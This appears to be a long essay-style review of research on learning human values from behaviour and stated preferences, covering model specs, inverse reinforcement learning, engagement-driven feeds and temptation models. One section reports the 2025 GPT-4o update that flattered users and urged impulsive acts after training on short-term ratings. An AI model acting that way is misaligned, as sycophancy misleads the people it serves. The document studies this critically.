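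OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI explains it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Within OpenAI's limits, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

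On this view, an instruction is strong evidence of what someone values, but other evidence can supplement it. The Spec discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this with him, but it should not act as though he had already changed his mind. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The same principle would support following the request of the man who asked a video company to stop recommending videos after eleven.

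Edelman and colleagues object that text alone gives a model no reliable structure for reasoning about values. Suppose developers tell an AI system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" does not determine whether the system should supply the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If the instruction later becomes "be helpful, but be safe", the system might start refusing every medical question, and the developers would struggle to work out which principle was responsible.

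Edelman and colleagues' objection is a good one against a list of slogans, but it is weaker against the Model Spec. The Spec gives examples and includes a chain of command that sets whose instructions take priority and which rules users can override. This makes it more like law, which Edelman and colleagues exempt because law has precedents and procedures for interpretation.

A chain of command is less useful when the five values conflict, as Mowshowitz notes they often do. He also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue and leaves more to the model's judgement. Developers in several countries now publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026)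 finds little independent guidance on how to write them and identifies eight open problems.

### Inferring motives from records and reasons

A specification written for everyone cannot include why a particular person acts as she does. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer this from people's screen recordings. A language model describes what the user did, groups observations that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on its conclusions from different days. In one example, a student uses AI for her coursework while looking into research careers, and the system infers that she loves learning but has too many commitments. The researchers' assistant, Dawn, then reserves study time in the student's calendar.

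In one evaluation, nine people rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. They rated the inferred motives as much deeper than an existing system's more factual statements (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but a study this small could easily miss a real loss.

In another evaluation, 12 people rated 140 actions that an assistant might take for them from 1 to 7. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, while actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is modest but direct evidence that inferring people's motives can make an assistant more helpful.

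Some of the system's guesses were wrong. It treated the time one man spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad. Another participant thought several statements about her were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break.

Asking people to judge such statements is also a problem because, as psychologists have known since the 1940s, people readily accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate, even when everyone has received the same one. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach one of the system's conclusions. Such reactions would be more convincing if participants could tell conclusions about themselves from conclusions about a stranger, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

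Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more mathematical method. The designer supplies a list of values, and the method learns from demonstrations how well each action serves each value. It also learns how much weight a particular person gives to each. If $R_i$ measures how well an action serves value $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight, the person's overall reward is

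$$R = \sum_i w_i R_i.$$

The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighting and on a choice of routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The main difficulty in the firefighting test was learning what each value meant in practice. In the route test, it was learning how much weight a person gave each value, because the values were correlated. If the safest road is usually also the quickest, for example, a driver who takes it may care about safety, speed or both. Since both tests were simulations, they show at most that the method can recover values that already have this form.

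Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) start from the reasons people give. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset pairs 1,618 real moral dilemmas with people's verdicts and their explanations in their own words. They built a list of 60 values from 3,783 expressions of value in such explanations. Language models reproduced people's verdicts only where most people agreed, and they drew on a narrower range of values than people did. This narrower range is a concern for both Dawn and the moral graph, which rely on language models to put people's values into words, because a model might describe an unusual motive as a more common one.

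### Whose account of value?

Decision theorists can object that designers build their own values into all these methods without saying so. A utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy the axioms. By contrast, the moral graph excludes slogans and merely useful criteria, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method can identify only the values on the designer's list. Gul and Pesendorfer did not want economists to second-guess people's choices, and would presumably object to software doing so.

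Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences are not neutral in practice. There are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask someone to make, so the researcher has to choose a few, using some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the researcher would need to ask about cases where telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise means giving something up.

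They are right that choosing the questions takes judgement, but excluding some of the answers influences the results more. If a researcher asks about the wrong cases and learns too little, somebody else can ask about others. But a researcher who decides that an answer does not express a real value may discard what the person most wanted to say. It helps if outsiders can inspect these decisions. Klingefjord and colleagues do better here than most developers of reward models, because a reader can trace each winning value in their graph back to what individual participants said.

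Humanists can object that a thicker model still describes a person's values as if they were fixed. Taylor thought that people partly shape their values by interpreting them. The moral graph study supports his view, since participants said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. Their cards therefore recorded interpretations that the interviews had helped to produce.

Edelman and colleagues want their models to allow for changes in values. They suggest counting a new value as an improvement if, from the person's own point of view, it corrects an error or omission in the old one. This works well when the person can look back and say what she had missed. But if Ana is fasting for Lent and loses her faith halfway through, she may think it more honest to stop, whereas in the first week she would have called that giving up. The model would need a rule for choosing which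 of her two opinions to accept.

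## Can values be recovered from behaviour?

Designers of richer models add interviews and reasons because they doubt that choices are enough to show what people value. Russell is more hopeful and expects machines to learn preferences mainly from behaviour, as long as they allow for people's mistakes. But allowing for mistakes requires identifying them, and a machine cannot do this from the actions alone.

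### Four explanations of the same lunches

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns those numbers into behaviour, called a *policy*. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and planner from it.

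Suppose Ben always chooses soup over stew at the canteen, and buys cake whenever it is by the till. His friends think he values his health and gives in when cake is within reach. The table lists their explanation alongside three others.

| Explanation | Soup | Stew | Buying cake | Walking past it | How Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His friends' view | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the higher number, unless cake is within reach |
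| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always takes the higher number |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Always takes the lower number |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list: soup, cake |

Every row predicts soup and cake, but a helpful machine would act differently depending on which row it accepted. If it believed Ben's friends, it would move the cake away from the till. If it thought he was fully rational, it would bring him more cake, and if it thought he was anti-rational, it would take away both the cake and the soup. If it thought he had no preferences, it would have no reason to do anything.

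Watching Ben for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows his whole policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the rewards and following a list. Ben's policy therefore cannot show which reward function is his. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits his behaviour would make its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

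Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot decide between these explanations by choosing the simplest, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Ben has to contain enough information to reproduce his policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The fully rational, anti-rational and no-preference explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to the policy, such as "give 1 to whatever he does, then pick the highest number". His friends' explanation takes more code because it also has to specify which actions are lapses and how strong each temptation is.

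We can also reverse the sign of every reward in their explanation and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them. Ben then behaves exactly as before. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether Ben values his health or wants to ruin it.

The proof holds for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. They support this by pointing out how intricate human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to say by how much. But the mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

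### What could settle the matter

People explain one another's behaviour every day and often agree, so they must be using something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann say people rely on *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals others are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. Most of us assume that a man who keeps buying cake is not trying to make himself miserable. Resource rationality and the noisy-choice rule behind most reward models are also normative assumptions. Both are reasonable, but a developer who adopts either has partly decided in advance which of Ben's actions to treat as mistakes.

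Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats nearly every hand he could have, but he is betting as if he had four tens. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The call is consistent with both of these opposite motives, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

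This supports the mentalists, who hold that a fact about Alice can settle what her choice leaves open. But it does not give them an easy method, because the inspector would need to know which of Alice's thoughts were about the cards, and inspecting her brain would not by itself show that. In practice we would watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, and interpret her play using the assumptions we already make about people.

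An observer can also change what happens to a person instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial and error which of several options is best. Suppose one podcast is good 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, but a distracted listener misses half of the good episodes. To her they seem good 40 and 20 per cent of the time. She will choose exactly as an attentive listener would if the podcasts really were that poor. The paper proves that when the distortion is fixed in this way, no record of choices, however long, can distinguish the two listeners.

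Confirmation bias is easier to detect with an experiment, because it depends on what the person already believes. If the service deliberately played bad episodes of a listener's favourite podcast, an unbiased listener would soon give up on it, while one who explained away every disappointment would keep listening. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the listener starts out confident enough, a limited run of failures can expose the bias with any reliability the observer chooses. The same test can fail for a fixed distortion like the distracted listener's. It also requires deliberately making someone's experience worse, which a company would find hard to justify to its customers.

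### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

No assumption about how people choose is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in that assumption distorts the values inferred from their behaviour. Researchers have studied this in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from a sequence of actions.

Some errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that someone who misjudges how noisy a person's choices are will still rank the person's possible policies correctly. Errors about how much a person discounts the future are much more serious.

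Suppose Ana values a reward next week at 0.9 of the same reward today. Suppose also that she gets 90 points for going from home to the library, loses 10 for each further week she stays there, and loses 100 when she goes home. On a one-week visit, she gains 90 points now and loses 100 next week, which is equivalent to losing 90 today, so the visit comes to zero. Longer visits also come to zero. Adding these points to her real rewards would therefore not change what she does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adjustments of this kind are always possible. Even if we correctly assume that someone is close to optimal, we cannot tell from her behaviour whether such points are part of her rewards.

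The library points do no harm as long as the discount is right. But suppose Ana's true discount is 0.95, and an observer who assumed 0.9 chose a reward function that happens to include these points. At 0.95, she loses 5 points on a one-week visit. If all the points were a thousand times larger, she would lose 5,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. A machine that planned for her with this reward function and the correct discount would keep her out of libraries without any evidence that she wants to avoid them.

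Skalse and Abate prove that errors this bad are possible however close the assumed discount is to the true one. They prove the same for small errors about what each action leads to. Since estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, developers cannot expect to get the figure exactly right. These results concern what an observer can guarantee, not how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration might prevent some of them. An observer who ruled out rewards for entering a building would avoid the library mistake, but would also fail to notice if Ana did love libraries.

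Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model of a person leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but they have to distort the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They think this is unlikely in practice. They then assume that the probability of each action depends on the reward in a smooth, regular way. Under that assumption,

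$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of behaviour},$$

where $c$ is a positive number that is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Better models of people then lead to better estimates of what they want.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers inferred where the players were trying to land, starting with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually replacing it with an imitation of the real ones. The estimates improved as the model became more realistic, without any sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad and had to infer only where it was.

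Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. If one assigns cake a reward of 0.01 and the other assigns it −0.01, the distance is tiny, but cake is worth choosing under the first and worth avoiding under the second.

The type of error matters as well as its size. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence. Treating a biased person as rational but noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But when the researchers modelled the bias correctly, most biases could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. In one example, a rational driver stays behind a slower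 car whether or not she cares about speed, because overtaking would not be worth it. A shortsighted driver who cares about speed pulls out to overtake, which shows that she cares about it. Even a rough model helped if it had the right type of bias.

An observer can also be wrong about the options someone had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot without this information will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot treats her choice as the worst one available and learns the opposite of what she wants. Recommender systems are prone to a milder version of this error, because their logs do not record what users would have chosen from the items they never saw.

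### Two selves with one feed

Ben's friends explained his cake as a conflict between what he wants on reflection and what he does on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a similar conflict in someone who uses a video feed. It compares the platform to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten them all. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would be better evidence that the guest wants more.

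In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each video has a probability $p$ (the content's *moreishness*) of appealing to the user's impulsive self, in which case the user watches another one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each video until it has had enough, and after each one it wants to continue with probability $q$ (the content's *span*). Watching a video also means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

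A visit has two parts. For an average of $1/(1-q)$ videos, the reflective self is getting what it came for. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, which cost time and give the reflective self nothing. The expected number of videos $T$ and the expected welfare $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

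The reflective self can predict all this, so if $S$ would be negative, the user never opens the app and both figures are zero. The table shows some examples with $W = 1$ and rounded results.

| Feed | Value $v$ | Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
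| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes double the number of videos watched. Longer-lasting interest also doubles the user's welfare, whereas moreishness and padding halve it. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart. If it kept increasing the feed's moreishness, engagement would rise from 5 videos to 14 and then suddenly fall to zero as the user quit.

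Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than another available feed only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and gives less value per video. An example of the second case is a long series of lessons when one short lesson would have done. They also prove that engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

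Some moreishness can increase welfare if better videos are also more moreish. Suppose the value of each video in the original feed rises from 3 towards 4 as $p$ goes from 0 towards 1. Welfare then rises from 10 to about 11.5 at $p = 0.55$, before falling to zero at about $p = 0.94$, where visits are also longest.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats what they watch as what they want. This usefully corrects the view that better incentives alone would fix recommender systems. But Kleinberg and colleagues simply treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is another normative assumption. Their equations assign no value to the impulsive self's enjoyment. Someone who thought that reflective selves were often joyless could give both selves some weight, and would then recommend a more moreish feed from the same data.

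They suggest that platforms use surveys to find out what sort of content they have. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. A large gap would be a sign of moreishness. However, the platform should not simply try to minimise that gap, because there would also be no gap if people never visited.

### What happens on real feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's ranking against what its users said they wanted. In a preregistered study, they compared the posts the engagement-based algorithm chose with those the same people would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to a political out-group. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that group,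 and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

The comparison is good because each user serves as their own control, but it does not show that people would be better off without the posts that upset them. Someone might feel worse about the other party after reading about a real scandal and still want to know about it.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X amplifies content that conflicts with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. The audit suggests this happens because Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested whether this is the cause. If they are right, X is making the kind of error that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, because it treats objections as signs of interest. Its scoring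 formula would make that error likely, since it rewards a predicted reply regardless of the reader's mood.

Economists have looked for the conflict between the two selves without relying mainly on opinions. In *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. They offered people temporary payments for using social media less, and let people set limits on their own future screen time. *Digital Addiction* (2021) reports that the payments had lasting effects, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests a lack of self-control, since someone who already used their phone exactly as much as they wanted would gain nothing from a limit. The economists fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control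 problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the recorded use, because participants knew how the experiment was meant to help them.

The 31 per cent figure depends on the economic model as well as the experiment. It also implies that more than two-thirds of people's use would remain if they had perfect self-control, so engagement may usually reflect something people want. Defenders of choice should find people's use of limits the most persuasive evidence against relying on engagement, because setting a limit is also a choice. Someone who sets a limit on Sunday and wishes on Monday evening that it were higher has revealed two preferences, but a recommender trained on viewing records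 learns only from Monday's.

### Twenty young adults design a feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked what people would do if they ran their feed's algorithm. The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they did not engage with those sources any more than with unreliable ones.

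In interviews, 20 of them designed a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, by choosing from 15 posts and ranking them. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, by a moderately large 0.67 standard deviations. Participants favoured trustworthy sources but still included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed.

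Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had shown a gap between their words and behaviour, excluding four who had not, and do not try to estimate how common the gap is. A participant could qualify by reacting to an unreliable post and then giving that kind of content one coin or none. The design task also measured what participants thought somebody else's feed should contain. The researchers chose this approach so that people would not feel they had to defend their own habits, but people often recommend worthier reading to others than they choose for themselves. The engagement feed reflected the habits of Facebook users in general, so it may not have matched what these 20 people would have clicked on.

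The interviews are better evidence of how users understand the problem. One participant liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of them, although he or she had not meant the like as a request for more.

### A chatbot that users rated too highly

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

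User ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy in two ways. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in training and had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that this new reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Ratings also persuaded OpenAI to launch the update. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users had rated it well in live comparisons with the previous version.

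A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click, because the user is judging the answer. But the user does so within seconds, before finding out whether the advice was good. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to resign in a rage, and it praises his courage. He may well press thumbs-up that evening and wish a month later that it had told him to wait. OpenAI has since said that it will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help in this case if the man connected his regret with the chatbot and was asked about it.

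OpenAI made several changes to the model's personality in the same update, so it is unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused. The episode still shows that asking users for their opinion is no safeguard if they are asked too early. The testers' unease was a more accurate signal than the many favourable ratings, but OpenAI gave the ratings more weight.

### Why believe what people say?

When people's words and actions conflict, critics of engagement usually trust the words. The best argument for this is that people can take more into account when they answer a question than when they scroll. In a survey, they can consider the whole evening, the next year, or a kind of feed that no company offers. People also back up some of their statements by restricting themselves, as when they complain of using their phones too much and then set limits.

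But people's statements about their values have systematic errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite research in which people sometimes reversed a considered view about a rational choice after hearing an argument for the other side. If reflection can lead the same person to opposite answers, a developer cannot simply defer to what people say on reflection.

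People can also be sincere and wrong about themselves. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. A platform that relied on these participants' predictions of their own behaviour would be misled. Biechy and colleagues imagine a user who reasons well from distorted impressions. If she told an assistant which option was best, she would repeat the distortion, and an assistant trained on her answers might learn to agree with her. Biechy and colleagues therefore do not let the observer in their model use what she says.

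People can also say what they want without having to act on it, and Park and colleagues' interviews did little to help predict choices about real money. A man who says he wants serious news may be describing the sort of person he would like to be. He may really value being that person, but a feed full of serious news would not necessarily make him happier.

Feeds that follow stated preferences could have their own bad effects. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted would reduce angry and hostile content, but might also show people more from their own political side. Kim and colleagues' participants kept a mix of views, which is somewhat reassuring, but they chose from a small set of posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced.

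There is therefore no good reason to always prefer either people's statements or their choices. A conflict between the two is more useful as a warning that at least one assumption about the person is wrong. A platform whose users watch a type of video for hours and then rate it badly should find out why before it recommends more. It could ask them again a week later, or offer a viewing limit and see who uses it. If people still say they regret watching, and also give something up to watch less, only an implausible account of how they plan could support the claim that they wanted the videos all along.

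### Where behaviour is a good guide

Driving behaviour seems to reveal preferences well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this work is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting.

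Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to drivers too, but the assumptions needed to infer drivers' values from their behaviour are easy to accept. Few people would dispute that drivers want to reach their destinations and have some idea how to do it. Drivers face similar choices repeatedly, and they find out the same morning if a road was slow. Companies that run platforms showing advertisements also benefit from keeping people on them longer, whereas road operators usually don't.

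Behaviour can also reveal how people weigh money against other things when they make large purchases. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. The taxes had varied too little for researchers to observe the effect of a cut, so they estimated people's preferences from how they bought, kept and traded cars. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only predicted what Danes do under the existing taxes could not have made that forecast. The forecast depends on the assumption that car buyers know roughly what they are doing, but people usually think harder about buying a car than about choosing the next video to watch.

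Behaviour is a much worse guide to people's values when they make a choice only once or twice, such as whether to have children, because they can't learn from repeated attempts. It is also a poor guide when the harm comes long after the choice, or when someone has designed the options to be hard to refuse. If Ana chooses soup over stew, her choice shows that she is willing to go without stew, but not that she is keeping a fast.

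People's values about their own habits fall somewhere in between. They rarely show in what a person watches, but they can show in how the person controls it. The man who asked for no more videos after eleven could show this value by setting a limit and leaving it in place for months. A platform could learn it from his behaviour alone, but only if it let him set a limit.

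## Can the missing values be rewritten as preferences?

The man who limited his own late-night viewing showed a value through that choice, although it did not appear in his viewing record. Defenders of choice-based models could likewise argue that every value on the critics' lists becomes an ordinary preference once someone describes the options in enough detail, and that current systems leave values out only because engineers have not put them in. The critics think some values do not have the form of a preference.

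Since the 1970s, economists and philosophers have tested the defenders' view by taking particular values that a simple ranking cannot express and changing the mathematics to express them. Most of these changes work, but they usually need information that a record of choices does not contain, and many make the theory compatible with more kinds of behaviour.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives a simpler version of the problem about the polite dinner guest. If one apple is left in the basket, the guest takes nothing. If there are two, she takes one. She could have taken an apple or nothing in both cases, so her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sen had earlier used the term *commitment*, in "Rational Fools" (1977), for knowingly choosing what is worse for oneself, as this guest does if she would have enjoyed the last apple.

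Sen's objection was not limited to politeness. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms.

Another of his examples does not depend on manners. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about the host from the longer menu. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that his choices are consistent if we rank what he expects to happen instead of the items on the menu. He likes tea in a house without drugs best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine.

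We could treat the apple in the same way, by counting "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome. Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the apple as it is and add a list of forbidden choices. Each entry on the list pairs a menu with an option that the norm rules out on that menu. If $A_N(S)$ is what remains of menu $S$ after we remove the forbidden options, the guest chooses

$$C(S) = \{x \in A_N(S) : x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in A_N(S)\},$$

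which means the best of the permitted options. Here the list has one entry, "the apple, when it is the last one". Removing it from the smaller menu leaves only "nothing". The larger menu has no forbidden options, so the guest takes an apple because she prefers apples to nothing. One ranking now fits both choices.

This repair works, but it supports Sen, because the observer has to know the norm before looking at the choices. An observer who could invent the norm afterwards could explain any behaviour by saying that every option the guest passed over was forbidden. The list also omits the reason for the rule. Someone who knows why a guest leaves the last apple can guess that she will also leave the last comfortable chair, but nobody could infer that from the entry about apples alone.

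Promises need a different fix because they connect one time with another. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards for separate moments, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a sum cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise. If Ben promises on Friday to phone his grandmother on Sunday, the call keeps a promise only because of what he said on Friday, which a description of Sunday may not include. An engineer can solve this by adding outstanding promises to the description of each day, or by scoring whole sequences of events. Either method works only if the engineer realises beforehand that promises are worth tracking.

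### Wanting to want something else

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt writes that this man can describe what moves him as "a force other than his own" (quoted in notes from Pomona College). The willing addict is happy with his addiction. If his craving faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back, according to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, does not care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, so a record of their doses would not distinguish them.

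In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) describe addiction without inner conflict. Their addict follows a consistent plan to maximise his utility over time, and the more he has consumed in the past, the more he wants now. Small changes can therefore have large effects. For example, a smoker's habit might be just strong enough to keep him at ten cigarettes a day. If he smokes eleven for a while, his habit strengthens and may lead him to twelve and then to twenty, while cutting down to nine may eventually lead him to stop.

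The theory predicts that people will consume less of an addictive good now if they expect its price to rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this was very fragile. It then tested the prediction using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet introduced, and found strong evidence that smoking fell before the taxes took effect. This shows that smokers look ahead, but not that they endorse their habit, since an unwilling addict who knows that cigarettes will soon cost more also has a reason to cut down early.

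The smoker in Becker and Murphy's theory may wish he had never started, but given his habit, he smokes exactly as much as he wants to. He would never pay anyone to lock his cigarettes away, so the theory does not easily explain why many people accept limits on their own future behaviour.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found a way to describe such people seven years before they defended "mindless economics". *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and therefore a menu. If she prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that also serves hamburgers, the hamburger must tempt her. If she also prefers the restaurant with both to one with only hamburgers, she expects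 to resist.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if her ranking of menus satisfies four axioms, the value of a menu $A$ to her is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here $u$ measures how good an option is when she has no alternative to it, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest $u + v$. If a more tempting option was available, she also bears a cost of self-control, equal to the difference in $v$ between the most tempting option and the one she picked.

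We can use this formula to tell Frankfurt's addicts apart by having each of them choose between a clinic, where he can only abstain, and his home town, where he can abstain or take the drug. The table also includes a man in recovery, whose craving is weaker. The numbers are invented, and abstaining has a temptation of zero for everyone.

| Person | $u$ (abstain) | $u$ (drug) | $v$ (drug) | Value of clinic | Value of town | What he does in town |
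|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Takes the drug |
| Willing addict | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Takes the drug |
| Wanton addict | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Takes the drug |
| Man in recovery | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | Abstains |

The unwilling addict would pay to enter the clinic, the willing addict would pay to stay out, and the wanton does not mind either way. Gul and Pesendorfer have therefore shown how an observer could learn people's wishes about their own desires from their choices. Critics who say that such wishes can never be preferences are wrong.

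But the formula leaves out some of what matters about these wishes. One unwilling addict may fear liver disease, while another finds his craving degrading. Taylor considered this difference essential, but both addicts would choose the clinic, so both could have the same numbers.

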